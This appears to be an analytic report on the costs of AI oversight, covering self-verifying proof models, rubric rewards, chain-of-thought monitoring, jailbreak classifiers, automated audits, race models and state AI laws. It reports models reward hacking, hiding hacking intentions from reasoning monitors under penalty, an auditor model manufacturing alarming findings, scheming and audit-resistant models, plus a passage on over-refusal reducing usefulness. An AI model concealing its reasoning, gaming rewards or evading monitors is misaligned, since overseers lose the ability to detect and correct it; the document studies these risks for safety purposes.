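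reward = 0.76 × (score of the proof) + 0.24 × (accuracy of the self-score) × (quality of the self-assessment)

An answer in the wrong format earns nothing. The table shows what the generator can earn if its self-assessment gets full marks for quality:

| Actual state of the proof | What the generator reports | Highest possible reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Complete | Complete | 1.00 |
| Minor errors | Minor errors | 0.62 |
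| Minor errors | Complete | 0.50 |
| Fatal flaw | Fatal flaw | 0.24 |
| Fatal flaw | Complete | 0 |

The generator always earns more reward for admitting a flaw than for hiding it, and still more for fixing it. Safety researchers also want models to report their own mistakes. DeepSeek had a more immediate reason to reward this, because a generator that rates its wrong proofs as correct can't improve them.

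As the generator improved, its mistakes became harder for experts to find and labeling took longer, so the researchers gradually automated it. The system checks each proof many times and uses repeated meta-verification to confirm any reported fault. If enough of the analyses that give the lowest score are confirmed, the proof gets that score. If no check finds a real fault, it gets full marks. Unclear cases are sent to experts or dropped from the dataset. This process replaced human labeling entirely in the last two rounds of training, and in DeepSeek's quality checks its labels agreed well with experts' judgments. However, if the verifier consistently overlooks some kind of error, the system labels those proofs correct and the next verifier is trained to accept them, which more checks may not fix.

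The finished model solved five of the six problems from the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad, enough for a gold medal. It scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a competition for American and Canadian undergraduates in which the best human score was 90. Experts graded the proofs.

These results required a great deal of checking. For the hardest problems, the model began with 64 proofs and checked each one 64 times. It then took the 64 best proofs, paired each with eight of the analyses from those checks, and wrote a revised proof for each pair. It repeated this step until a proof passed all 64 checks, up to 16 times. If every revised proof also received 64 checks, a problem that needed all 16 rounds would take about 8,300 proofs and 528,000 checks.

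That is far more than the extra computation debate would add to a rollout. DeepSeek used that much only on a few very hard problems, not throughout training, but the example shows that a lab will do an enormous amount of verification when this raises the score.

### Models that grade their own work

Proofs are unusual because experts largely agree on what makes one correct. Moonshot used a related method for tasks with no such standard. Its Kimi website uses research reports as an example of work that people usually regard as impossible to verify.

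*Kimi K2* (2025) describes a method that Moonshot calls a self-critique rubric reward. The model writes several responses to a request, then acts as a critic and compares them in pairs using three sets of rubrics. One set expresses the general values Moonshot wants in an assistant, another is meant to prevent reward hacking, and human annotators write the third for particular kinds of request. The critic's ranking provides the reward.

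Moonshot first uses existing preference data to teach the critic to judge, then keeps training it on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and code. Moonshot hopes that getting better at judging checkable work will also make the critic better at judging essays.

*Kimi K2* credits the method with improvements in creative writing, complex reasoning and understanding what users want. The model won 85% of its comparisons in a creative-writing benchmark, while the next-best model won 73%. But these scores are for the finished model, so they don't isolate what the critic contributed.

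DeepSeek extended the idea to its main models the following year. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) says the company no longer uses conventional reward models, which need extensive human labeling. For tasks that are hard to verify, the model being trained grades responses against rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves its judging along with its other skills. DeepSeek reports robust scoring and better performance with few human labels, so this form of oversight reduces the development tax too.

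| | Size of the verifier | What the verifier rewards | Effect on the model's scores | Furthest disclosed use |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Kirchner and colleagues | Typically about a thousandth of the prover's compute | Correct solutions that a weak model finds convincing | Half the gain from training for correctness alone | Research |
| Shao and colleagues | Same base model as the generator | Rigorous proofs and accurate self-assessment | Gold-medal results | Production training of a specialist model |
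| *Kimi K2* | The same model | Responses that do well against rubrics | Improvement reported, but not measured separately | Production training |
| *DeepSeek-V4* | The same model | Responses that do well against rubrics | Improvement reported, with fewer human labels | Production training |

The Chinese labs that put verifiers into production chose ones about as capable as the models they grade. That makes sense for a lab that wants accurate grades, but with verifiers like these, Kirchner and colleagues got accurate solutions that people struggled to check. The comparison is loose, because the labs had no sneaky prover and worked on different tasks. Still, it suggests that the verifier that raises scores the most may be poor at teaching a model to write for people.

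### The selection argument

These cases suggest why some oversight methods survive and others don't. A lab tries many training methods, keeps the ones that raise the scores it competes on, and drops the ones that lower them, even if the dropped methods make the model easier to oversee. This can happen without anyone at the lab being hostile to safety. After enough rounds of selection, most of the oversight methods still in use also improve the product.

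This argument fits most of the other schemes too. Labs kept Constitutional AI because it made assistants cheaper to train and less evasive. They adopted the useful part of amplification, delegating work to copies of a model, but dropped the requirement that a person's judgment set the standard. The argument also changes the role of cost in the sceptical case, because labs readily pay for oversight that raises scores. A method's effect on performance therefore matters more than how much compute it uses.

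The contrast between OpenAI's game and the later verifiers is only moderate evidence for this, because it has other possible explanations. The game trains on problems with known answers, and a lab that has the answers can reward correctness directly. The methods in *Kimi K2* and *DeepSeek-V4* give a lab a reward where it had no good one before, so they were much more likely to be adopted regardless of their effect on legibility.

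OpenAI's project may also have lost the people who would have developed it further, since three of the paper's six authors had left the company by the time it came out. Labs often describe the methods behind their successes but rarely announce that they tried something and dropped it, so OpenAI may have rejected the game because of the accuracy loss, or it may never have seriously considered using it.

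Debate is a better test of the selection argument, because Kenton and colleagues found that it raised accuracy compared with a lone AI judge. If that result holds on tasks without checkable answers, labs should start to use debate if the selection argument is right. If they don't, something other than performance is stopping them. Selection for capability is only a tendency, since labs do keep some safeguards that have drawbacks for them, such as leaving a model's reasoning monitorable.

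Selection for capability can also lead a lab to adopt only parts of a method. OpenAI's game produces a robust verifier, a sneaky prover and a legible helpful prover. The verifier can pick the best of many solutions, which would raise a lab's scores. Kirchner and colleagues suggest that the sneaky prover could write subtly flawed work for training critique models. A lab could adopt the verifier and the sneaky prover and discard the helpful prover, the only one of the three that writes solutions for people to check.

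### The case for a negative alignment tax

If labs select for capability, safety researchers could try to invent alignment methods that also improve capabilities. *The case for a negative alignment tax* argues for this strategy. In the best case, a method improves capabilities so much that even competitors with no interest in safety have to use it.

The post's main example is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which researchers developed for alignment and every major lab adopted because it made models much more useful. The post points out that GPT-4 is both more aligned and more useful than its pretrained base model, whereas an alignment tax would be expected to make the more aligned model less useful.

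Commenters on the post objected that this combines several effects that should be counted separately. One argued that running a safeguard always adds some overhead. An agent that considers the ethical consequences of an action as well as its chance of success takes slightly longer than one that considers only success. The same commenter pointed to refusals, a common complaint about models trained on human feedback. If a lab told its raters to reward only helpfulness and ignore harm, the model would probably seem more capable to users who want what it now refuses.

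Suppose human feedback makes a model 30 points more useful, because better instruction-following adds 33 points and refusals subtract 3. The method has a negative tax overall, but the refusals have a positive one. A lab that cared only about usefulness would keep the better instruction-following and drop the refusals, so a negative overall tax doesn't ensure that labs will adopt every part of a method.

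In reply, the post's defenders said that refusals are a small part of the difference between GPT-4 and its base model. They also distinguished methods that a developer can use for either safety or capability from methods that inherently improve both. The second kind is much safer from selection, because the developer can't remove the safety benefit without losing performance. DeepSeek's meta-verifier comes close to the second kind. It is meant to stop the verifier from inventing faults, and the automated labeling depends on the verifier reporting real ones.

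Another objection was that an alignment method is still a tax, even if it helps a little, when the lab could improve its model more cheaply by some other means. By this standard, a critic that raises accuracy by two points has a negative tax only if spending the same compute on a better judge wouldn't raise accuracy more. This test is demanding, but it is close to the comparison that a lab's managers would make.

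A third commenter accepted that alignment work might make AI more useful on average but argued that this is little evidence about the hardest problem, since building a safe and very powerful AI could still be more difficult than building a dangerous one. The post's defenders agreed. Methods with a negative tax are easy to get adopted, but they may still be insufficient.

### How long better graders will help

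More accurate graders are desirable because flawed grades make a model less useful. They might also teach it worse behavior, such as *scheming*, in which a model pretends to be aligned while secretly pursuing other goals.

Some safety researchers think that scalable oversight research is valuable mainly because it makes models more useful. They doubt that models will suddenly cause a catastrophe by exploiting a bad grader, because developers would probably have seen milder versions of the problem in earlier models. Others are less sure, because they think flawed grades could make scheming considerably more likely.

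This disagreement affects how much a lab's own incentives will lead it to improve its graders. A lab will fund better graders without outside pressure as long as they make its models more useful. But a scheming model could do its assigned tasks well, so reducing the risk of scheming may not improve the lab's scores. The lab would then stop improving its graders once the commercial gains ran out, possibly long before further improvements stopped making its models safer.

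Even accurate graders may help only for a limited time. Paul Christiano, who helped develop both debate and amplification, recently joined OpenAI's board. In *Paul Christiano*, a November podcast interview, Patel (2026) summarizes Christiano's view that fixing reward hacks and building better graders will help for the next few model generations. Christiano thinks no single current approach has better than even odds of letting people control superintelligence. The hope is that AI systems will work out a solution while they are rapidly improving.

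A few generations may not take long. Christiano estimated about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if development doesn't slow down.

Two verifiers now in production depend on an outside source of correct verdicts, which is one reason such verifiers might stop being useful. DeepSeek's proof verifier learned from experts' scores, and Moonshot's critic keeps learning from tasks with checkable results. Without such a source, the selection process has no reliable basis and may favor graders that merely give the model higher marks.

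### Properties that no score rewards

Selection for capability gives labs little reason to preserve qualities that customers don't notice and benchmarks don't measure, such as legibility to humans. Customers want correct answers, and those who never read the working lose nothing if it is unintelligible. In Kirchner and colleagues' experiment, the benchmark score kept improving while people were losing the ability to check the solutions.

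Customers value clear writing, and labs train for it. DeepSeek's rubric for proofs also requires clear justification for every step, since a proof that leaves too much out is incomplete. But legibility, as Kirchner and colleagues define it, also requires that people not be fooled by a wrong solution that looks similar. Clear writing doesn't guarantee this and may make a wrong solution more persuasive.

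That second half is especially hard to sell because it concerns how people would fare against a model that was trying to deceive them. Customers see no benefit from this protection if their model isn't trying to deceive them, and they may not find out if it is. Safety researchers care about the protection because they can't be sure whether a model is deceiving them.

Benchmarks can change what labs train for. Moonshot wanted Kimi K2 to make fewer unsupported claims, so it trained a judge to find factual statements that lack evidence in the text the model was given. It based the judge on the approach of the FACTS Grounding benchmark and used it to provide a reward. Kimi K2 then scored 88.5 on that benchmark, the highest of the six models with reported scores. Support in a document is also a kind of checkability, and it received attention once there was a recognized way to measure it.

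A similar benchmark for legibility would be cheap for simple tasks. Contractors who spent 45 seconds on each solution could judge 1,000 in 12.5 hours. A lab could report how often they accepted correct solutions and how often they rejected deliberately misleading ones, alongside the usual accuracy score. If large customers such as hospitals or banks asked for these rates, a lab might gain more from legibility than it lost in accuracy, particularly if a translator can keep the loss small.

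Such a benchmark would be much harder to build for the work that most needs it. People might need hours to judge a research plan, and the benchmark's designers would have to know which plans were wrong.

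## Oversight costs that labs already pay

Labs accept extra expense or possibly weaker results for safeguards that don't obviously make their models better at anything, so selection for capability can't explain everything they do. OpenAI and Google avoid penalizing what a model writes in its reasoning, even though such penalties might improve results for a while. Anthropic pays to run extra models that block dangerous requests, and frontier labs increasingly have one model audit another before release. If safeguards like these always made a lab lose ground to its rivals, competition should have removed them by now.

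### Leaving the reasoning alone

Reasoning models write out their thinking, called a *chain of thought*, before they answer. A second model can read that text and flag signs of reward hacking or deception. This works only if the text reflects what the model is doing, and a lab can make the monitoring unreliable by rewarding reasoning that looks good.

*Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation*, by Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI, found that a monitor that read a model's reasoning caught far more reward hacking in coding tasks than one that saw only its actions, even though the monitor was weaker than the model it monitored. The researchers then made the monitor's verdict part of the reward. Early in training, this produced a more capable model that hacked no more than before. With further training, the model kept hacking but stopped revealing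 its intentions in its reasoning.

A lab that leaves the reasoning alone therefore gives up that early gain. Baker and colleagues use the term *monitorability tax* for what a lab gives up to keep a model easy to monitor. The lab might release a slightly weaker model or one that is more expensive to run. They also list reasons a lab might stop accepting this tax. Shorter reasoning is cheaper and faster, but it gives a monitor less to read. A lab that wants to show the reasoning to users has to make it comply with the lab's usage policies, though it could easily have a separate model write a summary for users instead.

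OpenAI hid the reasoning of its o1-preview model from users to avoid this pressure. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, writes in *An Alien Mind* (2026) that the company has since "strived to maintain the rule of not supervising the reasoning process". Hiding the reasoning also made it harder for rivals to train their own models on it, which Pachocki describes as a secondary motive.

### Google's accidental penalty

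An accident at Google shows what this restraint protects. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts mistakenly applied to the model's written reasoning. It was a small run and not part of any production model. Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes the results from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026):

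| Measure | Change during training |
| --- | --- |
| Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions | Up 26% |
| Hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Share of reward hacks that the model did not mention | Up from 11.2% to 36.4% |

Anyone judging by the model's wording would have thought that hacking had fallen by more than half. If the model initially took 100 shortcuts in a given amount of work and left about 11 unmentioned, by the end it would take about 126 and leave about 46 unmentioned, roughly four times as many. This is only an estimate, because Google inferred the 26% increase from features of the solutions that tend to accompany hacking.

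The figures don't show that the penalty caused more hacking, which can increase during training anyway. There is better evidence that the penalty made the model mention hacking less in its reasoning. In a comparable run where the grader couldn't see the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking about as often at the end as at the beginning. Both runs were at one company, but the result agrees with what Baker and colleagues found when they applied the pressure deliberately.

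### The price of readable reasoning

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) estimates the tax by comparing models of different sizes. Models are generally easier to monitor when they reason for longer, so a lab can get similar capability and better monitorability by replacing a large model that reasons briefly with a smaller one that reasons at length. The smaller model uses more computation in total, and spending the extra on the large model instead would make it slightly more capable. The tax can therefore be stated as either extra compute or lost performance, much like Leike's.

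If the smaller model costs a fifth as much per token but writes eight times as many tokens, each answer costs 60% more. It may also take longer, and OpenAI didn't include time in its comparison.

OpenAI says it may become necessary to accept this tax as models improve and the stakes rise, but that isn't evidence that it already does. The evidence that labs accept a disadvantage for the sake of oversight mainly concerns their restraint in training on a model's reasoning, and that disadvantage is harder to measure. In two of OpenAI's frontier reinforcement learning runs, the reasoning stayed about as easy to monitor as training continued. But those runs don't show how much capability OpenAI could have gained by also training on the reasoning.

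Labs can at least measure the monitorability they are trying to preserve. OpenAI has released many of its monitorability tests and added the results to its published reports on several older models. Without such tests, a problem can go unnoticed. Cheng points out that when Gemini 3.1 Pro was released, outsiders didn't know it had unusually strong control over its written reasoning, because the benchmark that measures this didn't exist yet.

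Staff at competing labs also agree that readable reasoning is worth protecting. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025), which has co-authors from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, calls it a "new and fragile opportunity". This agreement may reduce the competitive disadvantage of not training on the reasoning, since a lab's rivals are less likely to do so either, but the position paper doesn't bind any of them.

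The restraint may also be becoming less useful. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that OpenAI's ability to rely on this kind of monitoring is "progressively diminishing". Models increasingly mix their reasoning with messages to people, tools and other AIs, and OpenAI has to supervise many of those messages. Models are also getting better at manipulating their reasoning and at solving problems without writing it down. Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026) relays a report that OpenAI's Astra would use "recurrent depth", a technique that lets a model work outside the usual sequence of thoughts.

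These changes mostly come from making models more capable or useful. If the report about Astra is right, OpenAI has kept its rule against supervising the reasoning but adopted a technique that could make the reasoning less informative. That would fit the selection argument fairly well. A lab may keep a safeguard while its cost is low, then let capability improvements weaken it.

### How Anthropic reduced a 24% overhead to 1%

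Anthropic's Constitutional Classifiers are models that check users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material, such as instructions for making chemical weapons. They guard against misuse but are not a scalable oversight scheme, because they don't check whether Claude has done difficult work correctly or honestly. They still show how engineering can reduce the cost of a safeguard.

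Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the first version of its safeguard cut the success rate of *jailbreaks*, attempts to trick a model into giving harmful answers, from 86% to 4.4% in tests. The safeguard also increased compute costs by 23.7% and the refusal rate on harmless requests by 0.38%, though the increase in refusals was not statistically significant. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) nevertheless says that the overhead and refusals had "limited the deployment viability" of the system.

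Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* describes how the company made its successor cheaper:

1. Anthropic replaced the separate checks on requests and answers with one classifier that reads both together. This cut successful jailbreaks by more than half but required 50% more compute.
2. It added a cheap screen, so that the expensive classifier reads only the exchanges that the screen flags. The screen can afford many false alarms, because a flagged user gets a second check instead of a refusal.
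3. It built the screen from a *probe*, which looks for signs of harmful content in Claude's internal activity. Claude produces that activity anyway when it answers, so reading it costs very little.

The successor adds about 1% to compute costs. In a month of use it refused 0.05% of harmless requests, a rate 87% lower than the original system's. It is also harder to defeat. Testers found one high-risk vulnerability in 198,000 attempts over more than 1,700 hours.

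Most of the saving comes from using the expensive check rarely. If a full check adds 30% to the cost of an exchange and the screen sends 2% of exchanges to it, the full checks add only 0.6% on average. *Can the safety tax be highly concentrated* used the same reasoning to suggest spending heavily on only the riskiest actions.

A lab could try this with debate by having a judge that uses little compute score every rollout, and holding a debate only when that judge is unsure. This would be harder to make work in training, because whenever the screening judge confidently approved a bad rollout, no debate would take place and the model would learn to produce more like it. Anthropic's screen has to withstand people who are trying to fool it, but Claude doesn't earn a reward when they succeed. The screening judge would have to withstand an entire training run, which the lone judge in Kenton and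 colleagues' study failed to do.

### A small model trained to audit

In an automated audit, a model called the auditor talks to a new model in many scenarios and looks for behavior that the developer didn't intend. Larger models tend to be better auditors but cost more to run, so a lab could afford more audits if a small model did them equally well.

In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained Anthropic's small Haiku 4.5 model to audit other models. They gave those models hidden instructions to behave in particular ways, then had Haiku investigate them. The researchers therefore knew what Haiku was supposed to find, just as OpenAI knew which bugs its contractors had planted for CriticGPT.

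Even so, good rewards were hard to design. When the researchers rewarded Haiku for how concerning its findings were, it learned to manufacture alarming ones. When they used a simple pass-or-fail reward on models with planted behavior, it learned to announce conclusions it hadn't established. Either auditor would be worse than none for a lab deciding whether to release a model.

The researchers got better results by having a judge compare two investigations of the same model. They also used models with no planted behavior for half of the training, which kept false alarms low. The best auditors stopped pushing for confessions and ran controlled experiments, varying the scenario or the wording to see how the audited model's answers changed.

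After training, Haiku matched Opus 4.6, a larger Anthropic model, on a composite score for auditing. It scored higher than Opus on audit quality (72.7 to 68.0) and scored 99.6 on avoiding false alarms. Its realism score rose from 4.6 to 14.0, compared with 13.1 for Opus. Realism matters because a model that recognizes an audit might behave better than it would with real users.

The auditor's skill also carried over to harder cases, in which developers had trained the hidden behavior into a model instead of putting it in the instructions. The developers had still planted that behavior, though, whereas a lab doesn't know what it might find in a model it is about to release. Rosu and Wang also cite recent work showing that the auditing systems labs use largely fail against models hardened to resist them. A cheaper auditor lets a lab run more audits, but they won't help much if the model can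 hide the problem from all of them.

Audits need little compute compared with training. Rosu and Wang analyzed 81,000 transcripts from their evaluations, less than 0.1% of the number of rollouts in Beam's training, although an audit may be longer than a typical rollout. The burden is larger if an audit finds something serious and the lab has to retrain the model or postpone its release. A lab's willingness to run audits is therefore weak evidence of whether it would accept a long delay, though some companies have paused or delayed work for safety reasons.

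### Why these costs are easier to accept

Classifiers and audits are easy for a lab to adopt because they are separate from the main training run. A lab can measure how much compute a classifier uses and how many harmless requests it blocks. If either is too high, engineers can adjust the classifier or turn it off without retraining the model, and they can replace an auditor that misses too much just as easily.

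Keeping a model's reasoning out of the reward is different because it has to be done during the main training run. If a lab penalizes the reasoning, it can't easily restore the model's openness afterward. But keeping the reasoning out of the reward requires no new system.

These safeguards also protect the lab's own product and reputation. Anthropic would suffer if Claude helped someone make a chemical weapon. OpenAI used its monitor while training a frontier model, which helped the team find and fix training-environment bugs that the model was exploiting. A model that learns to cheat on coding tasks is a worse product, so part of the apparent cost of safety is ordinary quality control.

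Debate, amplification and verifier games are harder to adopt because they replace the reward. If a scheme rewards the wrong thing, the lab may have to repeat an expensive training run. The lab also can't be sure of the cost in advance, because the careful tuning that Kenton and colleagues did for mathematics might not suit another task.

These differences can matter more than the amount of compute. Holding a full debate on a tenth of long rollouts would add an estimated 24% to the cost of generating them, about the same as the 23.7% that the first classifiers added to the cost of running Claude. A lab also stops paying for debate when training ends, while a classifier has to check every conversation. But Anthropic knew that its classifiers reduced jailbreak success from 86% to 4.4%, which gave it a good reason to work on reducing their cost. Nobody has a comparable figure for what debate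 would achieve on research plans.

Despite competition, then, labs will accept a small, known sacrifice for safety and give up some tempting gains to keep a model's reasoning informative. This is only weak evidence that they would triple the tokens used in training, as debate might require, or accept a loss of accuracy like the one in OpenAI's prover-verifier game.

Monitoring and audits also can't fully replace a better reward. They can reveal that a model has learned to cheat, but the lab still needs a grader that doesn't reward cheating.

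A lab could make debate easier to try by using it as an audit first. Two models would argue about a sample of finished rollouts, and experts would check some of the verdicts, but none of this would affect the reward. The lab would learn how much the debates cost and whether they caught mistakes that its usual grader missed, without risking a training run. It currently has only a modest incentive to try this, given the disappointing results of Yudelson and colleagues' sabotage tests.

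## Laws, commitments and agreements

A lab that won't pay for expensive oversight on its own might pay if its rivals had to as well, or if the oversight became cheap enough. Christiano distinguished these two ways of dealing with the cost in *Current work in AI alignment* (2020). The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarizes them as paying the tax and reducing it. Paying it means persuading individual developers to bear the cost or helping groups of them coordinate to do so. Reducing it means advancing algorithms that are already easy to align, or making existing algorithms easier to align.

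Laws and agreements are mostly ways to get labs to pay the added cost of oversight, whereas Kim and Lee's translator and Anthropic's cheap screen for dangerous requests reduce that cost.

### Why competing labs cut safety

In 2016 Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published *Racing to the precipice*, an influential model of an AI race. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates it as a race in which the firm with the highest score wins. A firm can improve its chances by cutting back on safety, which encourages the others to do the same. If the winner has been careless, a disaster may leave every firm with nothing.

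How far they go depends partly on how much they mind losing. With *n* equally matched firms, a firm's average payoff is:

*S* / *n* + (1 − *e*) × *S* × (*n* − 1) / *n*

Here *S* is the probability of avoiding disaster, and *e* measures how much a firm dislikes a rival's victory. Suppose there are two firms and *S* is 80%. A firm that places no value on a rival's safe victory (*e* = 1) has an average payoff of 0.4. A firm that doesn't care who wins (*e* = 0) has an average payoff of 0.8 and no reason to cut safety.

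*To regulate or not* (2019) adds that safe development can be slower as well as more expensive. In its model, an accident sets back only the careless developer, so a careful rival can gain from it. That assumption would fit a lab's public product failure better than a catastrophe that harms everyone.

### A game between two labs

Suppose two labs compete for a prize worth 100, and each decides whether to pay for an oversight scheme that costs 5. If they make the same choice, each has an even chance of winning. If only one pays, its model is weaker or comes out later, so its chance of winning falls to 30%. Each lab that skips the scheme adds 15 to the harm each lab expects.

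| | Other lab pays | Other lab skips |
| --- | --- | --- |
| This lab pays | 50 − 5 = 45 | 30 − 5 − 15 = 10 |
| This lab skips | 70 − 15 = 55 | 50 − 30 = 20 |

A lab gains 10 by skipping scalable oversight, whatever the other lab does. Both labs therefore skip it and get 20 each, though each would get 45 if neither did. This is a prisoner's dilemma.

A penalty changes the outcome if a lab expects to lose more than 10 from it. If a regulator caught only one in four labs that skipped oversight, the fine would therefore have to be above 40. A subsidy of more than 10 for each lab that pays for oversight would also work. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) studies both safety subsidies and the price of compute.

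A lab that adopts the scheme alone loses 20 through its lower chance of winning and only 5 through the direct cost, so reducing the effect on performance can help more than saving compute. If the scheme cost 1 and left a lone adopter with a 47% chance of winning, a lab whose rival adopted it would get 49 by adopting and 38 by skipping. A lab whose rival skipped it would get 31 by adopting and 20 by skipping. Adopting would be better by 11 in either case, without any penalty. Even at the original cost of 5, adopting is the better choice whenever a lone adopter keeps more than a 40% chance of winning.

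The dilemma also depends on how the harm arises. Suppose one careless lab is enough to cause the full harm of 30. If its rival pays for oversight, a lab gets 45 by paying and 40 by skipping it, so it does better by paying. If its rival skips oversight, the harm happens anyway, and the lab gets −5 by paying and 20 by skipping. Each lab therefore wants to pay only if it trusts the other to pay. Inspections that provided this trust could be enough to get both labs to pay, without any fine.

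*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a more pessimistic conclusion. In its model, the shared catastrophe cancels out of each player's decision, so players race for fear of coming second, however large the catastrophe is.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) rejects the payoffs that make racing look rational, arguing that supporters of racing may overestimate the prize and that racing makes opponents more likely to race. In the two-lab game, if skipping oversight causes the other lab to skip it too, a lab gets 20 by skipping and 45 by not skipping, so even a selfish lab should use oversight. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, 2026) similarly argues that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. These arguments hold only if rivals can see what a lab is doing and respond to it. Rivals can see a decision to slow down fairly easily,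 but not a lab's choice of grader.

### What a common rule could achieve

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) uses illustrative numbers to model a race among three labs, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human experts in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its compute to devote to capability research.

A lab accepts another month of delay only if the month reduces its accumulated risk of catastrophe by enough. For a racing lab, the required reduction is:

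*N* × *r* + *κ* × (*N* − 1) × *π*

*N* is the number of labs, and *r* is the monthly discount rate, 0.25%. *κ* measures how much a month's lead improves a lab's odds of winning, and *π* is the prize's share of everything the labs have at stake. Gan sets *κ* at 0.075 and *π* at 0.5, so the required reduction is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. Under a common rule that slowed all the labs, the required reduction would be 0.25% a month.

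Part of the gap arises because each lab bears only a third of the risk it adds, which triples the 0.25%. Competition for the prize accounts for the other 7.5%.

In this model, racing labs finish in 18 months with a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule extends the time to 69 months and reduces the chance of catastrophe to 6%. If the race continued but each lab had to account for all the risk from its own research, the chance would be 33%. Restraint by one lab achieves much less than a common rule because its rivals only partly slow down. A voluntary pledge to go slowly wouldn't hold, because each lab could gain by speeding up again.

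Gan takes the 75% and the 18 months from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind *AI 2027*, and chooses *κ* so that racing labs spend half their compute on capability research. The model's figures therefore aren't estimates of the real danger. The model is more useful for showing how labs might respond to a rule.

In one model, a regulator that makes every lab spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5% lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 53.6%. But the labs also raise capability research from 50% of their compute to 75%, which leaves none for serving customers. Real labs wouldn't go that far, because they need revenue from customers, which the model leaves out. But a lab required to use debate could still try to move faster in other ways.

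Reducing the tax can have the same side effect. In the model, if safety research became 25% more productive, the chance of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63% if labs kept to their original speed. But labs would respond by speeding up, so it would fall only to 66%.

### What existing laws require

California enacted the first of three similar state laws in September 2025. The text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used for reinforcement learning. A frontier developer with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework must explain how the developer sets risk thresholds, applies safeguards, uses outside assessors and manages risks from its own use of its models, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms".

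Developers must also publish a report with each new frontier model and tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. These incidents include a model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring, if this happens outside a test designed to provoke it and materially increases catastrophic risk. Developers must therefore report serious failures of oversight like this one, but the law doesn't require them to train with any particular form of oversight.

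New York's RAISE Act lists nearly the same framework topics. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026) shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. According to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*, enforcement begins in January 2027.

Illinois went further by requiring audits. LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) describes a yearly audit by an independent third party, with rules about the auditor's access and about publishing the results. The House passed the bill 110–0, so the audit requirement was not especially controversial. The law takes effect in January 2027, and the audits begin a year later. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) calls them compliance audits, which neither California nor New York requires.

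| Law | Main duties for large developers | Independent audit | Required training method |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| California SB 53 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 15 days | No | None |
| New York RAISE Act | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports within 72 hours | No | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Safety framework, model reports, incident reports | Yearly from 2028 | None |

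Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) groups parts of the EU AI Act with the California and New York laws because they generally require developers to assess risks and disclose how they manage them. At the *London Alignment Workshop 2026* (2026), Matthieu Delescluse of the EU AI Office explained how the Act's code of practice creates enforceable requirements for frontier developers. The code covers risk management but doesn't prescribe an oversight scheme such as debate.

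Article 14 is the closest the Act comes to a duty of oversight. It requires developers to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can understand what the systems can and can't do. Bodkin and colleagues note that the Act doesn't clearly specify how much understanding is required. Article 14 also concerns people who oversee a system in use, not the graders used to train it.

### Promises that a lab can revise

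The state laws could still make an oversight scheme binding if a lab chose to promise it. California can fine a large developer for breaking its own framework, so a lab that committed to using debate in its framework would have to do so. In Illinois, a compliance auditor could check whether it did. But if the lab promised only "appropriate oversight", the auditor would have little to check its training against.

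A California lab can also withdraw such a promise by publishing the new framework and a justification within 30 days. That gives it a reason to promise only what it is sure it wants to do anyway. The lab may redact trade secrets, which could easily include how it grades rollouts, but it must describe the redaction and keep the full text for five years.

The fines are small compared with what a frontier lab might gain by skipping expensive oversight. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, at most 0.2% of a large developer's annual revenue. Illinois allows up to $3 million for violations after the first. If the prize of 100 in the two-lab game were $100 billion, a lab would pay for the oversight scheme only if it expected a penalty of more than $10 billion, which is 10,000 times California's maximum. A lab whose violation became public could also lose customers or face several fines,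 but those losses probably wouldn't reach $10 billion.

These modest fines may be large enough to make labs write frameworks and report incidents, since doing so costs them little. A law that required labs to use a weaker model would need much stronger enforcement.

Federal policy has relied on voluntary commitments. *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* (Nolan, 2026) describes how a White House meeting in August led to a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models. In September, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which President Trump called "morally binding". *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that the accord calls for "four layers of controls and auditing", with outside evaluators and independent board oversight.

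The accord sets no penalties and doesn't limit the speed of development. Gan concludes that it wouldn't slow the race, although its audits could reduce risk if they led labs to put more effort into safety. The accord mentions possible future laws or regulations, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it only "a start".

### Could a standard name a scheme?

A legislature that wanted to require debate would have trouble defining it. Kenton and colleagues had to limit their critic to between 50 and 150 words and slow the model's learning to make training work. A lab could satisfy a loosely worded rule with a poor critic that the judge ignored, while a strict rule might force every lab to copy settings that suited one model and one set of mathematics problems.

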